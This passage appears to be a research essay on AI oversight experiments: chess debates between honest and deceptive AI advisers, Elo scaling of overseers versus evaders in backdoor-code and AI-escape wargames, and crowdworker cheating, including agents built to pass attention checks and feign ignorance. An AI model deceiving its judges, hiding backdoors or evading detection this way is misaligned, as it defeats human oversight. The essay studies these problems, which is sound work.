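The second debate had a clearer answer. White was about two pawns ahead after the honest AI's move and about two pawns behind after the deceptive AI's. Readers could question both AIs, with Willis answering for each. One reader asked about several variations, then bluffed by claiming to distrust both AIs and to be planning a different move. After hearing their replies, this reader was about 75% confident that the deceptive AI was the trustworthy one and chose its move, which was a blunder.

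The reader had not asked the honest AI about the capture that refuted the move, and later admitted to having been much too confident. The rules made this mistake more likely, because each AI could only answer the reader's questions and could not respond to the other AI. The honest AI had given a clue when asked about a different move, saying that a certain series of captures would win material but leave Black slightly better. The deceptive AI had offered the same series as its reason for the blunder. In a debate with rebuttals, the honest AI could have pointed this out.

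The experiment had another weakness, which Willis acknowledged. Because one person played both AIs and knew everything the reader had told either of them, the reader could not gain much by keeping information from one AI and comparing its answer with the other's.

### When the judge can follow only general principles

Willis doubts that debate will work as a safety technique when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. In chess, the right move usually depends on exact sequences of moves. If the judge is too weak to follow them, the debaters have to appeal to general principles, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre. A liar can do this as easily as an honest debater, so the judge cannot tell which of them is right.

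Game 2 fits this argument. The advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead with Max, and Zane noticed that Conor found it harder to defend good advice in general terms. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) also concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players can't follow.

The controlled study *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (Banovic, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined how an untrustworthy AI can gain people's trust. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), participants could be tricked into following a confident but untrustworthy chess adviser even when a trustworthy one was also advising them.

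In the original proposal for debate, the judge has to check only the point that decides the disagreement. In chess, this could be a single capture that the other side left out. Willis's second debate did not test this part, because the two sides never answered each other.

The advisers can also settle a disagreement by playing the game out from the disputed position. A deceptive adviser would then have to play well to win. Several readers thought this might settle chess disagreements too easily if players had enough time. Some decisions about AI can't be tried out first, so an experiment meant to resemble them would have to forbid playing the game out. One reader suggested asking for a single move in a position where strong players agree on the answer. The player then couldn't learn who was honest by seeing how earlier advice turned out.

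An honest adviser can also choose advice that the judge is able to use. Narayanan and colleagues show how an AI might select a move that suits a weak player, and a simpler plan should also be easier to defend. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) found that advice can be useful despite a large skill gap. In a dozen games of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, advice from a superhuman AI helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes surpass them. But the AI was trying to help, and the novices did not have to work out which of several advisers was lying.

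Willis's argument is therefore strongest where honest advice can't be simplified and the judge can't test a decisive point. Whether this happens may depend on the judge's skill as well as on the gap between judge and advisers. One volunteer for Deception Chess predicted that stronger players would be harder to deceive even if the gap stayed the same. Nobody has tested this, though engines of adjustable strength would make it easy.

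### Elo ratings for AI overseers

Elo ratings can describe any contest with a winner. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used them to model oversight between AI systems, calling the overseer the Guard and the system trying to defeat it the Houdini. Language models played both roles and received a separate rating for each.

The researchers used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for harmful behaviour that the Houdini has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company while the Guard tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

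Engels and colleagues then compared each rating with the model's general capability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra capability no longer helped. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra capability than defenders did. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but no better at hiding a working one.

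The researchers also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose general ability raises both sides' ratings equally, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able. Against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher, the Guard wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points each, the Guard wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time. Without the initial advantage, splitting the 400-point gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

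For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Debate's rate as the highest of the four, but that rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

The separate ratings for Guards and Houdinis are a useful idea for experiments on people. A chess rating measures only skill at chess, and a player may be much better or worse at spotting liars. The titled master who volunteered for Deception Chess admitted being much better at chess than at verbal trickery. Researchers could rate hobbyists separately as judges and as liars, but this would take many short contests, and Deception Chess produced only one result every few hours.

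### When machines catch up with the community

The skill gap between AI and a hobbyist community can also close or reverse, as it did in chess decades ago and is now doing in forecasting. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
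|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither difference in 2026 was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the teams were equal. In the spring, when the teams answered 99 questions, the data were consistent with anything from a lead of nearly five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

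The best individuals kept an advantage for longer. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, showed them likely at parity in July 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in the open Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that bots held half of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans.

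Even elite forecasters may therefore no longer be able to serve as the experts in a sandwiching experiment. Researchers can still wait to see which forecasts were right, but this is slower than consulting a chess engine, and separating skill from luck takes many questions.

A much stronger chess player can make a game interesting again by giving odds, which means starting without some pieces. The 'AI chess' directory on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2020 report that Smerdon, a grandmaster, beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played odds games against the engine Stockfish and found that it could not reliably win without its queen. This seemed to show that a large advantage in resources could protect a person from a far more skilled opponent.

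Developers have since built LeelaQueenOdds, an engine designed to play without its queen, and it does so much better than Stockfish. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set the traps that a weak player would fall into. It also had little or no training on positions in which it starts a queen down. Its failure to beat titotal was therefore weak evidence of what a program designed for the task could do. Experiments with lying advisers call for the same caution, because an engine that simply recommends bad moves may be much easier to see through than an AI trained to find the mistakes people are likely to make.

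### The roles that remain

Chess engines play better than strong hobbyists and can now explain their moves in ordinary language, so chess experiments no longer need hobbyists to supply the expertise. In October 2026, Princeton researchers released Queen, a language model that reads the output of a network taken from a chess engine, chooses a move and explains it. Queen's rating is 2697, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), but the language model's rating without the network is 514. A similar system could replace the three human advisers Zane struggled to recruit, though researchers would have to build a deceptive version and check that players found its explanations plausible.

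Hobbyists are well suited to being the advised player. A chess club can provide people at every level from beginner to master, and each can judge dozens of positions in an evening. To separate the effect of the skill gap from the effect of the player's own level, researchers could have players of different strengths take advice from the same engine, then repeat the experiment with engines rated a fixed number of points above each player. Forecasters could do similar work by judging arguments between bots, as long as the bots are better than the forecasters on the chosen questions.

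Strong players can also help prepare the experiment by identifying bad moves that would tempt a club player and judging whether an honest explanation could be clearer. For testing deception itself, people who are good at games like Mafia may be more useful than chess masters, because they have practice lying to people who expect it.

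## Genuine effort: inattention, AI-written answers and cheating

An experiment on the skill gap depends on the judge being weaker than the advisers. That stops being true when a chess player checks the advice with an engine in another window, or when a crowdworker pastes a debate into a chatbot. Oversight experiments therefore need genuine effort from participants, which means paying attention and making their own judgments.

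### Inattention, fake accounts and AI use

Inattentive participants are who they claim to be, but they skim the text or click at random. Their answers add noise and pull accuracy towards the level of guessing. Psychology researcher Justin Sulik said in the Association for Psychological Science article *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. He also warned that people who try hard can still briefly lose concentration, so one failed check does not make all their answers worthless.

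Fake accounts are a different problem, because the participant is not the person the researcher thinks they recruited. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data. His team showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, and 96% gave the Indian name. The team then interviewed suspicious participants by video and found that accounts others had assumed were bots were run by people, often with little English. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker accounts. This matters for oversight experiments because participants who cannot follow English cannot judge a debate in it, and one person with three accounts could cast all three votes when the answer is decided by majority.

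Unpermitted use of AI does the most damage to an oversight study, because the answers recorded as human judgments may come from a model. Suppose that debate raises the accuracy of honest judges from 60% to 75%, while a chatbot is right 90% of the time with or without a debate. If a fifth of the judges in each condition copy the chatbot, measured accuracy is 66% without debate and 78% with it. Debate then seems to help by 12 points instead of 15, and people look like better judges than they are. If the same share of judges copy the chatbot only when they have a long debate to read, the figures are 60% and 78%, and debate seems to help by 18 points. A researcher who doesn't know who cheated cannot tell whether the measured benefit is too large or too small.

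Removing the worst performers will not solve the cheating problem. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that suspected cheats on the platform Prolific outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

### Measured rates on crowdwork platforms

In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that classified the summaries as human or synthetic. Chatbots summarise text easily, so the estimate may not apply to other kinds of work.

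Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more ordinary survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It had multiple-choice and open questions, and they recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged as suspect anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted an answer to every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, though all participants had approval rates above 98%. Ye and colleagues had found in 2017 that a similar approval threshold made Mechanical Turk workers more consistent, but by 2025 it no longer kept out bad data.

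Some of the suspected answers were easy to recognise. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did. The suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67.4% of them answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Most of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin think some used AI for the open questions and clicked through the others without reading.

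The keystroke study of Prolific covered 928 participants between May and July 2025. Its researchers looked for pasted text and for answers longer than the recorded keystrokes could have produced, then checked each suspicious answer against the keystrokes by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted answers consistent with AI help or some other outside source, despite measures to deter this. According to the researchers' simulations, cheating at this level can shrink an observed effect by 10% and raise the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

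*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In its pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is an upper limit, since people also copy text for innocent reasons.

Two larger studies looked for AI agents that complete a survey on their own. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only five tests flagged many agents and hardly any humans. Among in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect and 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant.

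Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found few agents outside Mechanical Turk. Even on Mechanical Turk, the detected responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. Prolific paid for the study and built its main detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of people would still have a 29% chance of making no mistakes on 124 people, so the few detections on the other platforms could all be false alarms.

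| Study | What it counted | Prolific and similar platforms | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries probably written with AI | not measured | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | 8% | 83.7% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Text the participant could not have typed | about 9% | not measured |
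| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on any of five tests for agents | 6–19.6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Agents found by Prolific's tool | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The Prolific figures are compatible, because a person who pastes in one paragraph from a chatbot does not count as an autonomous agent. The 8% and 9% are the more useful estimates for an oversight experiment, since a judge needs to consult a chatbot only once to replace their own verdict with the chatbot's. Amazon Mechanical Turk announced that it would close permanently on 30 September 2026, so nobody can repeat the trivia comparisons of 2019 and 2022 with the same crowdworker pool. Those experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT, so their crowdworkers are unlikely to have had chatbot help.

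### Agents that pass the checks

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Westwood gave it an invented age, income and education. The agent kept track of its earlier answers and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

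The agent could also feign ignorance. When Westwood asked it for the capitals of the American states, it got 95.5% right playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% right playing someone who had not finished high school. Oversight researchers often exclude judges who know too much, but that would not exclude an agent playing a person who knows little.

Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that his agent only took surveys he gave it. To earn money on a platform, an agent would also need an account, a believable history and behaviour that did not look suspicious across many surveys. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. They complain that Westwood withheld his code, and he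 makes a similar complaint about Prolific's detection tool, which outsiders cannot test.

CloudResearch requires participants on its Connect platform to show government identification and a matching selfie. This makes it harder to create fake accounts in bulk, but it can't stop a verified person from letting an AI agent do the work.

The cost of running a good agent is another obstacle to cheating. Zhang and colleagues invited independent experts to build agents that could pass as human. Their tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer knew every test, and that agent escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Debate experiments pay more. Khan and colleagues paid judges $35 an hour, so a judge would earn about $13 in the 22.5 minutes that agent took, which is more than the agent cost to run.

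Agents are also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran freely available models on their own computer, where the only running cost was electricity. These agents avoided detection about as well as commercial ones. No single check caught every agent, but written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did.

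### AI use among judges of debates

These rates give a rough idea of how much AI use could have distorted the crowdworker experiment by Carro and colleagues, who recruited on Prolific and told judges not to look anything up. Suppose 9% of the 92 people in the debate condition, or about eight, asked a chatbot after reading the debate and got the right answer. Since 59% of the group began with the wrong answer, about five of the eight would have switched to the right one. The group's net gain was 15 correct answers, so cheating at this rate could explain about a third of it.

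The real share may be smaller, because judges only had to pick an answer and state their confidence, which is hardly worth consulting a chatbot for. But this also makes cheating harder to detect, because a judge can photograph the screen, read the chatbot's answer and click it without leaving any pasted text or unusual typing. Asking judges for a short written reason would give researchers something to check, though it might also make honest judges think harder than they otherwise would.

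### Cheating in chess, trivia and forecasting

Hobbyists can cheat in the same ways as other participants, but their reasons differ. Letting a machine play gains little for someone who plays for enjoyment but may gain a lot for someone who wants rank or a prize. Prizes can therefore attract cheats as well as encourage effort.

Online chess sites usually look for cheating by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Suppose that honest players of a certain rating choose the engine's favourite move half the time. If their moves are independent, an honest player would match the engine on at least 32 of 40 moves about once in 11,000 games. A site that used this threshold to check a million games would accuse about 90 honest players. Investigators therefore need several games, or other signs such as taking equal time over easy and difficult moves. A player who consults the engine for only three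 moves in a game would gain about 1.5 extra matches on average, which is well within ordinary variation. The number of accounts that a site closes is also a poor measure of how common cheating is, because it leaves out cheaters the site did not catch.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) shows how hard it is to detect cheating in a small experiment. Five players rated from 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 positions, alone and without an engine or AI. A program had generated the positions, so nobody could have seen them before. One player was accidentally shown an engine's solution to a puzzle, which Epoch AI excluded from that player's score, and got 9 of the other 19 right. The two best players scored 75%. The answer key came from the engine Stockfish, so anyone who used it throughout should have scored close to 100%, which makes constant cheating unlikely. Occasional cheating would not be detectable,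 because with only 20 puzzles each, large differences in score can easily arise by chance. For example, a player rated 2035 scored 75% while one rated 2265 scored 50%.

Trivia players can look up answers. Quizbowl discourages this because a player who stops to search may lose the question to a faster rival, but a language model given the question as it is read aloud can now answer before the reader finishes. Exceptional skill can also look like cheating, as it did with the gifted trivia player whom Bowman and colleagues excluded.

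A forecast is the hardest of these answers to check, because it may be just a number. Some tournaments openly admit bots, and researchers can exclude those entries, but they can't tell from the number alone whether a human entrant copied it from a bot.

Reputation, live play and moderators all discourage cheating. A player with years of results under one name has much to lose from a ban, and regular opponents notice sudden improvement. At an in-person tournament, a moderator can see whether anyone is using a phone. But these restraints protect an experiment only if researchers use them. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited trivia players for an anonymous online game, so players did not risk their standing in the community if they cheated.

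An open invitation can also attract people from outside the community. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes how AI-generated responses affected a podiatry survey, and lists refusal to give professional details as a warning sign. Researchers recruiting chess players could ask them to sign in with their usual playing account.

### The cost of safeguards

| Safeguard | Cost | Effect on the sample | Weakness |
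|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Almost none | Remove some honest people who briefly lost concentration | AI agents pass them |
| Approval thresholds | Almost none | Remove newcomers | Did not prevent AI use on Mechanical Turk |
| Supervised sessions | Staff time for every session | Lose people who are unavailable or dislike being watched | Hard to run with hundreds of people |
| Unseen items | Writing and testing new questions | Remove nobody | An engine or chatbot can still solve them |
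| Keystroke records | Software, and checking suspicious cases by hand | May deter people who value privacy, and wrongly catch those who draft answers elsewhere | Miss judges who only click |

Blocking copy and paste is easy, but it worked badly when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Asking people not to use AI may work better with a more cooperative group. On Prolific, the rate of suspected AI use fell from 8% to zero after such a request, though with 50 people in each condition the drop could be due to chance. The request also deterred some AI agents. Anthropic's Claude refused the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30.

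Some safeguards designed for crowdworkers would fail with hobbyists. Zhang and colleagues found five effective tests, including a "reverse shibboleth", a question that a machine can answer and an ordinary person usually cannot. Westwood suggests that naming three-quarters of the state capitals could reveal an AI agent, but many trivia players could name all fifty, so a researcher who used such questions on a trivia team would exclude its best members.

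Supervision avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well people perform. Rilla, Werner and colleagues consider live video sessions, in which participants answer aloud, the most reliable form of verification, but these sessions take far more staff time. Supervising a community that already meets takes less, because one moderator can watch a whole room at a chess club or trivia tournament. Supervising 500 crowdworkers at home means arranging hundreds of calls.

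## Who volunteers and who is missing

A moderator can keep engines out of a chess club but has no say in who joined it, so a study that recruits from the club risks selection bias, the error that arises when participants differ from the people the conclusion is about. Low ecological validity is a separate fault, in which the task, setting or stakes differ from the situation the study is meant to inform. A study in which professional AI overseers judged debates about science-fiction stories would have the right participants but might have low ecological validity. Having trivia players check an AI agent's real work would solve the task problem but might introduce selection bias.

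The economist List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, divides the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in everyday life into four parts:

gap = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Δ_S comes from studying the wrong population and Δ_P from some invited people declining to take part, so both are forms of selection bias. Δ_E comes from the artificial environment and Δ_A from people's awareness that researchers are watching, so both concern ecological validity. The size of each part depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, a Quizbowl tournament with AI teammates involves the right population for conclusions about how trivia players use AI, but perhaps not for conclusions about AI overseers.

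### From the hobby to the final sample

Competitive hobbyists are a selected group long before researchers recruit them. People who take up competitive chess or debating usually have free time and some talent, and many give up if they lose too often. Those who remain enjoy the activity enough to continue.

Only some of them then join the study. In List's model, people take part if what they expect to gain, plus the payment, outweighs the trouble and whatever else they could be doing. Higher pay therefore brings in people who are less keen. The researcher's choices also affect who takes part. For an experiment described below, economists recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments. Any entrant could take part, but the economists concentrated on highly ranked players, and 107 of the 206 held master titles or better. Linnemer and Visser (2015), in *Selection in Tournaments*, model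 chess players who decide whether to enter partly according to their current form, which only they know. A researcher who recruits at a tournament may therefore meet players who are playing better than usual.

Finally, some participants drop out, and researchers remove others, as Feng and Boyd-Graber did with people who answered very few trivia questions. Losing people for reasons unrelated to the method they are testing narrows the sample but keeps the comparison between methods fair. If one method causes more people to leave than another, the comparison also becomes less fair.

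### What random assignment protects

If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of 100 student debaters will judge debates and which will judge consultancies, the two groups should be about equally clever, patient and suspicious. A difference in accuracy too large for chance to explain is then due to the method, provided that everyone uses the assigned method, nobody's result affects anyone else's, and the researcher records a result for every judge.

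Assigning volunteers by coin flip makes the two groups similar to each other, but not necessarily to the people who will oversee AI. Senn (2022) makes the same distinction for clinical trials. Trials rarely have the resources to show properly how a treatment worked in different subgroups, and Senn calls any answer about its effect outside the trial "highly speculative".

To see how large the error can be, suppose an oversight method raises skilled judges' accuracy by 15 percentage points and other judges' accuracy by 3. If a share s of a group is skilled, the group's average gain is 15s + 3(1 − s) percentage points.

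| Group | Skilled judges | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 90% | 13.8 |
| Crowdworkers | 20% | 5.4 |
| Target group | 50% | 9.0 |

Each experiment's result is correct for its own participants. For the target group, the hobbyists' result is 4.8 points too high and the crowdworkers' result is 3.6 points too low. The results look contradictory, even though the method works the same way in both experiments.

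The choice of pool can also change which method appears best. Suppose a rival method adds 8 points for everyone. The original method would beat it by a wide margin among hobbyists, lose to it among crowdworkers, and beat it by one point in the target group.

### Reweighting

If the researcher knows which judges are skilled, they can reweight the sample, counting some participants more heavily than others so that it has the same mix as the target group. Each person's weight is their type's share of the target group divided by its share of the sample. Among the hobbyists, skilled judges get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the others get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Among the crowdworkers, skilled judges get 2.5 and the others get 0.625. With these weights, both experiments give an average gain of 9 points.

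Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 100 hobbyists, the ten unskilled judges carry half the weight, so a few odd answers from them can shift the result. If answers are equally variable in both groups, the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 36 people drawn from the target group. For 100 crowdworkers, the equivalent is 64 people.

In *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022) worked out which traits the weights should include. They give the example of a trial in which 75% of patients have a genetic mutation that makes a treatment work better, compared with 30% of the target population. The weights must include every trait that, like this mutation, changes the effect and differs between the groups. Including a trait that differs between the groups but doesn't change the effect only adds noise. Chess rating might be such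 a trait, since chess players and AI overseers would differ greatly in it, but it may not affect how much a debate helps them. Including a trait that changes the effect but is equally common in both groups makes the estimate more precise.

Reweighting therefore needs information that oversight researchers often lack. They must measure the relevant trait in their participants and know how common it is in the target group, but AI oversight has no agreed target group. Every type of person in the target group must also appear in the experiment, because the weight for a missing type would require dividing by zero. Bowman and colleagues had good reasons to leave out two participants who outperformed the model, but no weighting of the remaining eight could show how the method works for people as able as those two.

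### Chess players and the centipede game

Economists have long debated a similar question, whether strategic skill learned in a game or sport carries over to the laboratory. One dispute concerns the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. If the first player stops immediately, they get $4 and the second gets $1. If the first player passes and the second stops, the first gets $2 and the second gets $8. The amounts keep doubling, and if nobody stops in six turns, the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64.

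Game theorists solve this by backward induction, reasoning back from the last turn. On the sixth turn, the second player gets $128 by stopping or $64 by passing, so they should stop. Knowing this, the first player should stop on the fifth turn, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The game should therefore end immediately with $4 and $1, although both players would earn far more if they kept passing.

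*Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped the centipede game at once, which ordinary participants rarely do. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (Causal Methods, 2020), a teaching page that analyses the same data, reports that all 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped immediately, as did 22 of 29 international masters, the next rank down. Among students, the rate was 7.5%. Palacios-Huerta and Volij thought that chess players reason backwards by habit and expect other chess players to do the same. In a laboratory experiment, they found that students also came closer to the theoretical solution when they knew their opponents were chess players.

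*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) repeated the tournament experiment as closely as possible at the two American tournaments mentioned above. Only 3.9% of the chess players stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did. The players faced anonymous opponents in another room but probably assumed those opponents were also chess players.

Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play a game that tests backward induction more directly, because one player's gain is the other's loss and generosity and trust play no part. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57.3% of pairs, a player found this solution at the first opportunity and kept to it. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the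 winning totals followed a less obvious pattern (1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100), and only 12.6% of pairs found the solution at the start, even though these players practise looking ahead.

The fifteen players who made no mistakes in either version of Race to 100 had ten chances to stop the centipede game on the first turn and never did. So the American players didn't pass because of an inability to reason backwards. Levitt and colleagues point out that passing paid well, since first players who passed on the first turn earned an average of $44.85, instead of the $4 they would have earned by stopping. They also suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, because some agree to draws in advance or arrange to split prize money. One grandmaster whose game went all the way to the end said he trusted his opponent as a friend.

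A habit of cooperation among chess players should also have affected the first experiment, unless customs differed between the tournaments. Players' expectations of their opponents may explain more. The first player risks $2 by passing but gains at least $12 if the other player passes too, so passing is worthwhile if the other player is more than one-in-seven likely to pass. At the American tournaments, about 90% of second players passed. Two groups of equally skilled players could behave in opposite ways only because one group expected opponents to stop and the other expected them to pass.

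Grandmasters stopped every time in one study and never in the other, so reweighting by chess title could not reconcile the results. Both teams had measured skill carefully, but the difference evidently came from some other trait. Researchers who recruit from a single debate society or trivia forum also risk missing such a trait, because its members may share expectations about one another that members of another club do not.

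### Soccer players, poker players and unpredictability

The other dispute is about games in which a player has to be unpredictable. A soccer player who always aims penalties to the left is easy to stop. The minimax solution is to choose each side with particular probabilities, with no pattern from kick to kick, so that the goalkeeper cannot gain by guessing.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional soccer players and college students play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick, then a game that was new to both groups. The professionals played close to minimax in both games and the students did not, which suggested that skill on the field transfers to an abstract task.

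Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce this result with American soccer players or professional poker players. The soccer players were further from minimax than students in one of the games, and none mentioned unprompted that the experiment reminded them of penalties. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, then reanalysed the original data and concluded that the students had followed the theory more closely than the professionals. People who choose at random should vary around the predicted proportions, just as twenty people who each toss a coin 100 times will not all get 50 heads. The professionals' overall choices varied too little. Professionals who chose an option too often in the first half of the experiment also tended to choose it too rarely in the second, as if correcting themselves.

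Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, used a simplified version of poker with the usual poker terms, which gave skill a better chance to transfer. They recruited 34 university students who had played poker for more than four years on average and 42 with no poker experience. Because everyone came from the same student population, the comparison between hobbyists and others is unusually clean.

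In the simplified game, one player should bluff with half of their weak hands, and the other should call with three-quarters of theirs. The experienced players called at the right rate overall, while the novices called too often. Both groups bet too often, but the experienced players were closer to the correct rate. The novices improved, and in the second half of the experiment the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Each pair played at most 200 short hands, so on this task a little practice gave the novices much of the benefit of years of play.

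Some of the experienced players gave the researchers records of their online games, and those who bet aggressively online also did so in the experiment. A familiar setting can therefore bring out habits unrelated to the skill a researcher wants to study.

### The make-up of the pools

Researchers can reweight a sample only by traits they record, and they have recorded little about competitive hobbyists. The trivia players in the 2019 study were anonymous, so nobody can check how their age, sex or education differed from the crowdworkers'. The student debaters at New York University were better educated than the general population and probably younger.

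Of the 211 players who moved first in the study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, at least ten were women, because ten held titles reserved for women. There may have been more, since women can also hold the general titles or no title. The data are more informative about skill. The players who were not grandmasters, international masters or federation masters had an average rating of about 2145, whereas Levitt and colleagues put a strong club player at about 1800. A study of "chess players" may therefore include very few average club players.

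Crowdworkers aren't a sample of the public either, because they are only the people who join a platform and pass its filters. Epidemiologists who recruit volunteers over the internet face a similar problem. According to Keiding (2016), they generally downplay sampling and focus on adjusting for differences among those volunteers.

In oversight experiments, participants' opinions of AI may matter more than their age or sex, because someone who distrusts AI may reject good advice as well as bad. Researchers do not seem to have compared hobbyists' opinions of AI with crowdworkers', but the way they recruit probably affects which opinions participants hold. Deception Chess found its volunteers on LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI systems that lie. Feng and Boyd-Graber offered trivia players a game with explanations from an AI, which would have attracted people curious about AI and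 put off those who disliked it.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

The clearest evidence that attitudes to AI affect who takes part comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced software developers. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI tools to speed up their work, but according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

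METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers proposed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they proposed.

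More developers than before turned the study down because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said the risk of spending twenty hours on a job that AI could finish in two was too painful. Some were also less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR thinks its figures probably understate the real speed-up, although the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

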